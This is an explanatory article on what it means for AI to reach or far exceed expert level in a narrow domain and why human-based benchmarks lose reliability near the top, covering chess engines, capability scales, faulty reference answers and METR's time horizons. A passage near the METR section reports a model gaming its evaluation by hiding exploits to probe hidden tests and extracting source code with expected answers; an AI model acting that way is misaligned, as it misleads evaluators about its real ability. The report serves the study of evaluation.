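# AI at the Level of the Best Human Experts and Far Beyond It in a Narrow Domain

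## What "expert level" and "far beyond expert level" mean

Chess is the standard example of a task at which computers went from far worse than people to far better. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a 1957 program played at about beginner level, and programs took about another 49 years to pass the best human. For part of that time the contest was close. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost to an improved version 3½–2½ the next year. Three matches between top players and programs in 2002 and 2003 were drawn. In November 2005 Ruslan Ponomariov won a game against the program Fritz, the last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions.

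A system is at expert level in a field if it performs about as well as the best human specialists, who win some comparisons with it and lose others. Deep Blue was at this level in 1997, when it won two games against the world chess champion, lost one and drew three. A system is far beyond expert level if it is better than every human by a margin that people do not close with more effort, as today's chess engines are. Both definitions apply within a narrow domain, meaning a bounded class of tasks with a shared standard of success, such as Go, reading chest X-rays or proving theorems.

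Games in which the engine starts with fewer pieces give an idea of how far chess engines have surpassed humans. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which a version of Leela, an open-source engine, started without a rook. Its opponents ranged from good club players to an International Master (one title below grandmaster), and they had ninety minutes each plus thirty seconds a move. The engine moved at blitz speed, played up to a dozen games at once, and won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. From this the project estimates that, in a slow game, an International Master would be an even match for Leela without a rook, and a strong grandmaster would be an even match for it without a knight. One day's play is limited evidence, but results against stronger players are consistent with it. In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players alive, played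 sixteen blitz games against Leela, which started each game without a knight, and lost thirteen of them, as the Leela contributor Larry Kaufman reported in the forum thread *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025).

### Arbital's scale of relative ability

Arbital, a wiki about mathematics and AI, has a finer division than "expert level" and "far beyond expert level" on its page *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*. The steps mostly describe a system's ability relative to particular people, usually the ones who build or operate it.

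| Step | Meaning | Arbital's example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | The system can do nothing its operators cannot do | Chess in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | Weaker overall, but capable of a surprising move | Chess in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | Wins some, loses some | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally able people | Chess just before 1996 |
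| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice adds nothing | Chess around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | The ceiling lies far above people, or the field is so rich that they cannot see how the system wins | Speed at arithmetic; first signs in Go in 2017 |
| Optimal | Nothing could do better | Checkers in 2007 |

The dates are rough. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik, the world chess champion, 4–2, but four of the six games were draws, so "always wins" was not literally true. A companion page, Arbital's *Superintelligent*, handles this better by dividing the step in two. A weakly superhuman system usually beats the best people and always beats most people, while a strongly superhuman one beats everybody by a significant margin. Deep Fritz was weakly superhuman at most. "Far beyond expert level" roughly means strongly superhuman.

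Arbital has two definitions of efficiency. On the scale above, a system is efficient once human advice no longer improves it. The wiki dates this for chess to about 2016, when teams of a human and an engine were starting to lose to engines alone, though a note on the page says this claim lacks a citation. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* has a stricter definition, under which a system is efficient relative to an observer if it never makes a real error that the observer could systematically predict.

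The stricter test applies to both estimates and choices. An efficient system may not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in a star, but you would have no reason to expect its estimate to be 10% too high, because it could use any reasoning that led you to expect this and correct the estimate. You also couldn't think of a plan that would serve the system's goals better than the one it picks. Arbital compares the system's estimates to short-run share prices, which are often wrong, although hardly anyone can reliably tell whether they are too high or too low.

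By that test, a chess engine is efficient relative to an ordinary player, who will never find a mistake in its moves. It is not efficient relative to a grandmaster with hours to think, because some of the moves that the grandmaster thinks are mistakes really are. So one Arbital page says chess engines reached efficiency in 2016, and another says they have not reached it. The two pages probably conflict less than they seem to. If a grandmaster objects to thirteen engine moves and is right about only one, the engine does make errors that a human can see, but following the grandmaster's advice would still make it play worse.

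A commenter on the same page doubts that much depends on efficiency, arguing that neither a system's economic value nor the safety problem changes in kind when the system becomes smarter than people in every way. The reply there is that efficiency is still a useful idea, because it answers anyone who predicts that a very capable system will overlook a plan that a person can think of. Both points seem right, but the commenter's matters more for comparing expert level with what lies far beyond it, because a system can be far beyond human ability without being efficient.

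The order of the steps can fail in two ways. A person can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly with a little practice, so a program that also plays perfectly is optimal but can only draw against that person. In a more complex game, a system may play far better than any master overall but still sometimes choose moves that masters can see are wrong. The best Go programs, for instance, fall for certain tricks that would not work on a person.

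### The percentile scale

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) uses percentiles instead. It rates both narrow systems and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means a system that matches people across most tasks. Level 1 ("Emerging") means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Level 2 ("Competent") means at least the median of skilled adults. Level 3 ("Expert") begins at the 90th percentile and Level 4 ("Exceptional") at the 99th. Level 5 ("Superhuman") means better than all humans. The percentiles include only people who have the skill, so the paper would compare a system's written English with that of adults who are literate and fluent in the language.

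Defining levels by percentile lets anyone compute a system's level, given a sample of people and a test. But Morris and colleagues' labels don't match the terms used here. In a field of 100,000 practitioners, a system at the 90th percentile has 10,000 people ahead of it, and one at the 99th still has 1,000. Expert level in the sense of "level with the best specialists" therefore starts somewhere in the upper part of their Level 4. A program that narrowly beats the champion and a chess engine that beats strong masters despite starting without a rook are both Level 5, because a percentile cannot express a margin over the best person.

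The examples show how much judgement goes into the grades. Morris and colleagues put Deep Blue at Level 4 although it beat the world champion. That is defensible, since AI Impacts points out that winning one match did not make Deep Blue the stronger player overall. They also put AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the leading Go professionals in 2016 and 2017, at Level 4, whereas Arbital saw the first signs of strongly superhuman play in the computer Go of 2017. Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate.

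### What the word "superhuman" runs together

Part of the difficulty is choosing which people to compare systems with. Morris and colleagues use skilled adults. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult", and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. These choices are reasonable for judging general ability but nearly useless for judging a specialised skill. Fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist, so a program that reads X-rays as well as a weak radiologist reads them better than 99% of people. In a narrow domain, it is more useful to compare a system with the median professional, the best individual, and the best team with time and tools. A system can surpass one of these years before another.

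The tools available to the people in a comparison also matter, and Morris and colleagues leave open whether they should have any. They give the example of a self-driving car. If ordinary drivers now have driver-assistance technology, it is more informative to compare the car with a driver who has it. People can also get better by learning from machines. AI Impacts thinks the highest human chess rating on record is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs to learn from.

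Quality is separate from speed and cost. *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (Grace, 2015) distinguishes a machine that can do what a person does at any price from one that can do it at a person's price, and notes that the first could arrive years before the second. In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 met the first standard but not the second on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. It scored 87.5%, while paid online workers averaged about 64%, but it attempted each puzzle 1,024 times and cost roughly $3,000 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person.

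Extra time also helps humans at chess when the engine starts with a handicap. Playing without a rook against grandmasters from the world's top fifty, with three minutes each plus two seconds a move, Leela had won 39 games, drawn 11 and lost 9. The project estimated that its play relative to humans was about 600 rating points weaker in slow games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes another contest, in which the engine gave up its queen in return for a knight. Results against the first masters were so lopsided that the organiser allowed an extra second per move, and even then only one player, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. So some of the engine's advantage in fast games comes from its opponents' lack of time. In games without a handicap, humans still lose when given extra time, which is why the definition above depends on whether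 more human effort closes the gap.

A third distinction is between average and worst-case superiority. A system is superior on average if it does better than people across typical cases. It has worst-case superiority if there is no case, even one picked by an opponent, in which a competent person would reliably have done better. Suppose a program misses two cancers in a hundred where a good radiologist misses five. The program is better on average, but if any radiologist would have caught the two tumours it missed, it lacks worst-case superiority, and a hospital has a reason to keep a human reader despite the program's better average. The hospital would not have this reason if the program's two misses were among the radiologist's five.

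Published results mostly concern averages, but worst cases affect some of the grades in the percentile scale. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" and no higher because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible text. People also make serious mistakes. In the second game of his 2006 match, Kramnik, the best player in the world, overlooked a checkmate in one move that a beginner could have pointed out. A system can therefore be better than people in the worst case without being perfect, as long as its worst mistakes are not ones that people would have avoided.

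Domains also differ in headroom, which is the distance between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Noughts and crosses has none, so nothing can be far beyond expert level in that game. Checkers programs already play optimally, so they have no room left to improve. Chess must have a ceiling too, since no program can do better than perfect play, but nobody knows how high it is. Stockfish's developers report that version 19 of their engine gains up to 44 points over version 18 on the Elo scale, which rates players from their results against each other, and that it wins more than three times as many pairs of games as it loses. ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* discusses Frederic Friedel's guess that an effectively unbeatable machine would be rated about 4000, compared with the highest human rating of 2882.

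People are poor judges of how much headroom there is above the best humans until they see a system outperform those humans. According to Arbital, Go players had believed they were one or two stones (the unit of handicap in Go) below God, but after seeing AlphaGo they thought the gap was more like three or four. Headroom also depends on what one measures. In adding two numbers, there is very little room to beat people on correctness but enormous room to beat them on speed.

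Optimal play is also often different from winning. Perfect play secures the best result the position allows against a perfect opponent. In a drawn position, a perfect player that chose randomly among the moves that keep the draw might well score worse against grandmasters than an engine that chose moves they find hard to answer. The Leela versions that play without a rook do well partly because they keep the position complicated until the human makes a mistake.

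### Whether the word means anything outside games

Some writers conclude that "superhuman" is too vague to be worth using in most fields. Their best example is persuasion, which covers many different skills. A speaker can be good at persuading strangers or colleagues, in writing or in person, about taxes or religion, for ten minutes or for life, and someone unmatched in writing may be very poor in person. People can therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is superhuman at persuasion. Grace observes that because an AI's skills are uneven, it would be far better than people at many of them by the time it had every human skill, so even "human-level" is misleading. Arbital discourages "human-equivalent" for much the same reason.

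Calling a system "superhuman" requires specifying the domain, even where a single score measures performance. Critics of the word mostly accept the usual reply that its meaning is clear in such cases, as with the result in chess. In 2019, OpenAI's Dota 2 program beat the reigning world champions at a version of the video game with a restricted choice of characters, which justified calling it superhuman only at that version. Likewise, a chess engine can't be called superhuman at a variant with altered rules until someone has trained and tested it on that variant.

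A second reply does not need a single score. If a system does better than every person on each dimension that anyone cares about, the word applies however the dimensions are weighted. If it does better on some and worse on others, it has no overall standing, and an honest report gives the result for each dimension separately. On this view the objection is right about mixed cases, which are currently most cases outside games, but a system can still be far beyond expert level on a stated measure.

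### Four cases

A pocket calculator is awkward to classify. Morris and colleagues place it at Level 0, "No AI", because their scale is meant for AI systems, while Arbital uses arithmetic to illustrate strongly superhuman ability. Both can be right. A calculator is far beyond every human in speed, but not in correctness on the definition used here, because effort closes that gap and a careful person with paper and an hour will get the same sum. This also explains why calculators trouble nobody, since a person can slowly redo whatever a calculator does.

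A chess engine is far beyond expert level by almost any definition. It beats the best individual human player at any speed and at trivial cost, and Stockfish's developers say that version 18 is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware. It is not optimal, since each new version still beats the last, and according to Arbital it is not quite efficient relative to grandmasters.

CheXNet, a 2017 model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, beat three of the four radiologists in its developers' comparison. That result is expert level, since the model did better than most of the specialists and worse than at least one. A comparison with four people cannot show where the model stood among all radiologists, let alone whether it had passed the best of them. If a single gifted radiologist still beat such a model, it would become superhuman on the day she retired, without having changed.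 "Far beyond expert level" requires a margin so that the verdict does not depend on one person. Average accuracy on pneumonia also does not show how well the model handles rare presentations or a disease it was not looking for.

Whether a persuasive chatbot counts as expert level or far beyond it depends on how much the claim specifies. In a 2025 experiment that was heavily criticized for its ethics, researchers let language models post on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own opinions, without disclosing that they were AI. The researchers reported that the models changed more minds than most human users did. Taken at face value, this shows only that the models were more persuasive than most people on that forum, in writing, with strangers who had asked to hear the other side. Showing that a chatbot was far beyond expert level even at this one task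 would require it to beat the best available human persuaders by a wide margin, after they had been given time to prepare and help with research. Cost and scale would have to be reported separately, because a chatbot that only equalled the best human persuader in any single conversation could still hold a million conversations at once, which no person can.

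## Why tests built on human experts stop working near the top

Most claims that a system matches or beats experts rest on a test in which people usually have one of two roles. Some take the test, and their scores form the human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group on the same tasks under stated conditions. Others supply the reference answers, which the test counts as correct. Such tests work well when the system is clearly worse than the people involved, less well as it approaches their level, and for some tasks not at all once it has passed them.

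### How a human baseline is made

Researchers make a human baseline by recruiting people and scoring their answers the same way as the system's. The result depends on whom they recruit, how much time and which tools they allow, and how they pay. Suppose that on a hundred chemistry questions, graduate students working from memory get 55 right on average, professional chemists get 70, and professional chemists with a library and a full day get 85. A model that gets 75 right is better than the professionals without the library and the extra time, but worse than those with them. Pay matters too, because a flat fee rewards people for finishing quickly, while a bonus for each correct answer encourages them to check their work.

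*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how AI developers report chemical and biological evaluations, covers most of what a reader needs to judge such a comparison. Developers who follow it state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them, how much time they had, how they scored, and any important differences between their test and the model's. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why one would be infeasible or uninformative. But the standard only makes these choices visible, so two developers could both follow it and reach opposite conclusions about the same model because one recruited students and the other specialists.

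Software gives some idea of how large these effects are. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has timed programmers on a large set of tasks, and several outsiders have since criticized the results in detail. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one task, writing code that matches up payments arriving in different currencies from different time zones. The specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

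METR's task times depend heavily on which experts METR timed. According to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR understood that its times were those of a generally skilled programmer and that a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. A "ten-hour task" might therefore take a specialist one hour. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers.

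Human completion times can also understate how hard a task is when they leave out the people who failed. METR averages only the successful attempts, so if two programmers finish in five hours and eight give up after ten, the task counts as a five-hour task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' measured abilities by 28–47%, since the tasks they solve are harder than the recorded times suggest. If the recorded times are all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from each other, the estimates change by a factor of 2.3.

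The same reanalysis found that errors in the baseline barely affect the measured rate of improvement. The time models take to double their score changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models equally cancels out when they are compared. So a poor baseline weakens the claim that a model is as good as an expert much more than the claim that it is twice as good as last year's. There might be an exception if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, which ErnestScribbler could not test. In that case the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and models would be improving faster than measured.

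Showing that a system is far beyond expert level requires an even stronger human baseline, because the system must be compared with the best person rather than the average. A small sample, such as the four radiologists in the CheXNet comparison, provides little evidence of how well the best person would perform.

### When the reference answers are wrong

Errors in the reference answers are harder to spot than a weak baseline, and they do their worst damage to the best systems. The effect is easy to calculate for a test made of yes/no questions. Let *p* be the share of questions that the system answers correctly, and *q* the share of reference answers that are correct. If the system and the experts who wrote the reference answers make their errors independently, both are right on a share *pq* of the questions, and both are wrong on a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). A yes/no question has only one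 wrong answer, so they also agree when both are wrong. The system's measured score is therefore:

measured score = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

With reference answers that are 95% correct, this gives the first three rows below. The independence assumption does not hold for the last row.

| System | True accuracy | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| As accurate as the experts, with different mistakes | 0.95 | 0.905 |
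| Better than the experts | 0.99 | 0.941 |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Copies the experts, mistakes included | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The perfect system scores 95% because the experts were wrong on 5% of the questions, while the system that copies the experts' answers scores 100% despite repeating their errors.

Independent errors lower the maximum score and slightly shrink the gaps between systems, but they don't put systems in the wrong order by themselves. The formula equals (1 − *q*) + (2*q* − 1)*p*, so when *q* is 0.95, each extra point of true accuracy still adds 0.9 points to the score. The order goes wrong when some systems share the experts' mistakes more than others do.

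Let *q* be the share of questions that the experts got right, and *s* the share of their mistakes that a system repeats. On the questions that the experts got right, the system's score and true accuracy are identical. The rest add (1 − *q*)*s* to its score and (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*) to its true accuracy. The score therefore exceeds the true accuracy by (1 − *q*)(2*s* − 1), which is positive if the system repeats more than half of the mistakes and negative if it repeats fewer.

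Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the reference answers to 50 of them are wrong. System A gets 930 of the 950 sound questions right and repeats 40 of the experts' mistakes, so it scores 970. System B gets 940 of the sound questions right and repeats only 5 of the mistakes, so it scores 945. A scores 25 points higher than B, even though A was wrong 60 times and B was wrong 15 times.

A system may well repeat the mistakes of the experts who wrote its test, because developers often train it on labels from the same kind of expert and because some questions mislead nearly everyone. A very high score can even be a sign of trouble. On a large test whose reference answers are 95% correct, a system can score 98% only by repeating at least 60% of the experts' mistakes. But people rarely know what share of the reference answers is correct. They could ask a second panel to check the first, but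 experts with similar training, such as doctors who went to the same medical schools, are likely to miss many of the same things.

### Manheim's argument

David Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, argues that this is a general problem, and that people often won't be able to tell when a system becomes far better than the best humans. His argument has roughly four premises:

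1. For many tasks, researchers measure a system by comparing its output with what human experts consider right.
2. This comparison tracks real ability only while the experts are better than the system.
3. Once the system is better, some of its correct answers differ from the experts' answers and count as mistakes.
4. Many fields have nothing to replace the experts with at that point, such as a competition or a proof that anyone can check.

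His main illustration is an imaginary history of chess in which researchers measure programs by asking grandmasters to grade their moves. In 1970 the program Mac Hack VI could play decently but was no match for a grandmaster, and for decades the grades would have ranked its successors more or less correctly. By the late 1990s the grades would have started to fail, because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won, and ten years later they would have been meaningless. This did not happen because programs can play each other, and the result of a game does not depend on anyone's opinion of the moves.

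In Manheim's medical example, a system detects a cancer on a scan in which no doctor can see one. The doctors' label is "no cancer", so the detection counts as a false alarm, and the more of these cancers the system finds, the worse its score. Manheim concedes that humans will eventually be able to see the outcome, because the patient may have an obvious tumour a year later, but he thinks it unlikely that anyone will check.

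That concession is more important than he suggests. Suppose doctors find cancer in 50 patients' scans, and another 10 patients turn out to have had cancers too faint for the doctors to see. A system that flags all 60 patients has ten false alarms when scored against the doctors' labels. The patients' records a year later show that those ten flags were correct and that the doctors missed ten cancers. If someone keeps the records and scores the old scans again, the fourth premise is false in this case and the conclusion doesn't follow.

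Later outcomes are also imperfect reference answers. Some tumours that appear within a year will have started after the scan, so a system that correctly gave the all-clear would look wrong. Others grow so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone, so a system that finds them may be accurate without being useful. Hospitals also follow up patients more closely after a suspicious scan, which hides misses by both doctors and the system. And by the time a year has passed, the developer may already have replaced the system that was tested. These problems make the measurement slower and noisier, but they don't limit it to the experts' own level of ability.

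The argument is much stronger for treatment than for diagnosis. Manheim imagines a system that recommends a medicine that would work better than anything the doctors would choose, but that they believe would harm the patient. The doctors refuse, so no outcome shows who was right. A scan reading can be checked later because the disease develops whether or not anyone believed the system, but evidence about a treatment exists only if someone acts on advice that looks wrong to them. A clinical trial could settle the matter, but the people who would have to approve it think the treatment is a mistake.

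Manheim also applies the argument to self-driving cars, where it seems weakest. He accepts that they have fewer accidents than human drivers, which is an objective outcome. But because the cars obey the speed limit, he says, nobody knows whether they would still be safer than people at much higher speeds, and they might be far better than human drivers without anyone noticing. That could well be true. Nobody has run that test, but someone could run it on a closed track, whereas it is hard to see who would test the rejected medicine.

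The second premise is also a little too strong. An expert can sometimes recognise a better answer that she couldn't have found, for instance when a chess engine shows a grandmaster the moves that follow. How far this helps depends on the field. Manheim is right about tests that experts mark at the time, and he is right that we learn little from success on contest problems once people and machines both get full marks. Where later events show which answer was right, people will probably find out late, and only if they look.

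### Broken questions in hard tests

Tests in mathematics and programming still depend on people to write the questions and the checks, even though these tests seem more reliable because no expert has to judge whether a program runs. Recent audits have found many faults in both the questions and the checks.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems with hidden tests that check whether a model's fix works. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Because of how the problems were chosen, this rate does not apply to the whole set, but the 82 faulty problems alone make up about 16% of the full 500.

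The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which makes the faults more serious. If a test accepts only one way of fixing a bug, a model that remembers the original fix will pass, while a model that works out an equally good fix may fail. The model that remembers the fix is in the same position as the copying system in the table above.

FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, also contained errors. In June 2026 Epoch published an update that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, so a single faulty one can change a score by 2.3 percentage points.

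Researchers used both tests for a long time before these faults mattered much, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a test has 500 questions, 25 of which are broken so that no correct answer passes. If one system solves 150 of the 475 sound questions and another solves 200, the second wins however the two do on the broken questions, because its lead of 50 is greater than 25. Now suppose one system solves all 475 sound questions, while another solves 465 but also gives the wrong answer that passes on 15 of the broken ones. The second system wins by 480 to 475, although it solved fewer sound questions.

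The broken questions also become easier to find as systems improve. They make up 25 of the 350 failures, or about 7%, for the system that solves 150 questions, so nobody has much reason to suspect them. When a system solves every sound question, the broken ones are its only failures. This probably helps explain when auditors found the faults in SWE-bench Verified, since they started from the problems that models kept failing.

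### METR's time horizon

One way to keep a test useful is to add harder tasks, which requires a common scale of difficulty. METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. A model with a twelve-hour horizon has an even chance at a task that would take a person twelve hours, however long the model itself takes.

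Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR runs each model about eight times on each task, then fits a curve to predict its chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* says how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

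Progress by this measure has been very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, as about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced part of its task set and found that the doubling time for the whole series since GPT-2 was still 196 days.

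The figure for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. As Lee explains, METR can only bracket a model's ability if it has some tasks the model can do and some that it cannot, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Suppose we know only that a model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks. Under the formula, its horizon is 8 hours if *b* is 2, 16 hours if *b* is 1, and 64 hours if *b* is 0.5. On one-hour tasks, the three curves give success rates of 98%, 94% and 89%, which are hard to tell apart with a modest number of tasks. On sixteen-hour tasks, they give 20%, 50% and 67%, which are easy to distinguish if the test has enough tasks of that length. METR's set has too few, and METR warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

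With too few long tasks, the estimates depend increasingly on the method of analysis. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following sparse data too closely (METR, 2026). The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models, for which the data were better.

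Broken questions also make very high success rates hard to measure, and longer tasks would not fix this. One might reasonably care more about the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated that measuring this would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, no model could score above 98%, so even the best model would have a measured 99% horizon of zero.

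Strong models can also pass a test by exploiting its faults, which shows some ability but not the ability to do the task. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts.

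The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for a machine. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

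A more basic limit is that the scale covers only tasks that people can do. A model with a one-year horizon would have an even chance of finishing a task that takes a person a year, but the chart couldn't show a task that no person could finish, however long they had. Even a one-year horizon is hard to interpret because, as METR points out in its note, all the tasks in one of its main sets are self-contained, while most human projects that last for months involve working with others.

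Results from real work suggest that how tidy the tasks are already matters. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October the company's agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of research tasks that needed two to four hours of human work, up from 23% in March. The success rate varied widely by type of task, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam adjusts OpenAI's data for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes, compared with about 9 minutes for Google's.

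Projections based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' estimates, and Naam concludes that the chart is badly misleading about real work. He may be right, but he is comparing extrapolated horizons with company estimates, and METR's human baseline could explain a good part of the gap. If specialists at these companies are ten times faster than METR's programmers, only a factor of three or four is left. That could plausibly come from the differences between METR's tasks and real work, which Witkin quotes from METR's own paper. A computer can score every task automatically, none of the tasks involves other agents, and few have limited resources or penalties for mistakes.

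METR has started to change its tests in response to these problems. In September 2026 it tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on five tasks, including a constrained competition to train a small language model quickly and a dataset of rated conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave a broader update, with new evidence on models' ability to do AI research. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

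Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes the new material as a mix of much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the results useful, although the best recent models were graded "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

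The longer tasks can measure stronger models, but the open-ended ones bring back the problem Manheim describes, because METR's staff judge whether the evaluations that models design are good. This probably does little harm for now, since the models are still around or below the level at which the staff find the models' work useful. If a model designs an evaluation that is valuable for reasons the staff can't see, they will mark it down.

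## Measuring a system that no human can match

Researchers can still measure a system in several ways when people can no longer compete with it or reliably mark its answers. Most of these methods need something that only some fields have, such as opponents, a known best answer, or an outcome that arrives later.

### Play between machines

In a competitive game, programs can play each other, and their results determine their Elo ratings. The Elo formula converts the difference between two ratings into an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. For a player whose rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's, the expected score is

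*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Under the Elo system, two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5, and every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. Suppose two engines are rated 800 and 1,000 points above the human champion. Against the champion, the first has odds of 100 to 1, or an expected score of 0.990, and the second has odds of about 316 to 1, or 0.997. When the engines play each other, the 200-point gap gives the first an expected score of 0.24 and the second 0.76.

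Games against the champion would therefore be a poor way to tell which engine is stronger. Ignoring draws, the weaker engine would lose about 10 games in 1,000 and the stronger one about 3. To detect that difference by a common statistical standard (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), each engine would have to play the champion about 2,200 times. If the engines played each other, about 27 games would be enough. Even the 44-point gain (an expected score of 0.56) that Stockfish's developers claim for their latest version would take only about 500 games to detect.

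Manheim points out that a grandmaster who played an engine couldn't necessarily tell whether it was slightly better than him or far better.

Ratings from games between engines are a less reliable measure of how far engines are ahead of humans. Comparing the two groups requires a link, such as an old engine that played human champions and later lost to newer engines. Adding up the gains from one engine to the next assumes that if an engine gains 100 points against its predecessor, it gains as much against everyone else. But it might have learned to exploit a weakness that only its predecessor has. The tricks that beat even the best Go programs show that this is a real possibility.

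Games between engines also become less informative near perfect play. Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, suggested that future engines might draw nearly all their games, even when one had much less computing time. The formula would then give them equal ratings. In most fields, such as reading X-rays, programs can't play matches against each other at all.

### Handicaps

A handicap makes games between a human and a much stronger engine informative again, and the handicap that makes the contest even measures the engine's lead. If an engine is estimated to be 1,000 rating points stronger than a grandmaster, and starting without a knight lowers its strength by 1,000 points, each side should score about half. A few dozen games will show whether the estimate is roughly right.

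In chess, Leela's lopsided win over Nakamura, in which Leela played without a knight, suggests a very large lead. In Go, a handicap gives the weaker player extra stones at the start. In January 2018 Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, took a two-stone handicap against Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, and still lost. That was a single game, so it is much weaker evidence of the size of the gap than a match would be.

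These results are hard to convert into a single number that holds across opponents and time limits. A missing knight matters much more between grandmasters than between beginners, so it has no fixed value in rating points. Time matters too, as the estimated loss of 600 points in Leela's slow games showed. Handicap games also reward posing problems that people find hard to solve, and an engine that chose moves only by their theoretical result might be bad at that. If its starting position were lost against perfect play, every move would be equally bad by that measure, and it would have no basis for choosing the one a human would find hardest to answer.

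Handicaps could work in some fields other than games. One could give a program that reads X-rays blurrier images than radiologists get, and measure how much blur makes their scores equal. But this would still require knowing the correct answer for each X-ray, and blur might affect a program differently than it affects a person.

### Distance from perfect play

A few games have a known best result, so we can measure a player against perfect play. In 2007 researchers proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Their proof combined a search from the opening position with tables of every position with ten or fewer pieces.

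Chess has similar tables for positions with seven or fewer pieces, including the kings. A computer builds a table backwards. It starts with all the checkmates, adds the positions from which a player can give checkmate in one move, then those in which every move by the opponent leads to one of these positions, and so on. Any position it never adds is a draw.

With such a table, a tester can count an engine's mistakes without asking another player. Riis distinguishes harmless mistakes from serious ones. A player who could force mate in 10 moves but chooses a move after which it takes 20 has made a harmless mistake, because the position is still won. A serious mistake turns a win into a draw, or a draw into a loss. Suppose a champion makes a serious mistake in 400 of 10,000 table positions, one engine in 50, and another in 5. The tester then knows how the two engines compare and also how little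 either could still improve, which the tester could never learn from games between them.

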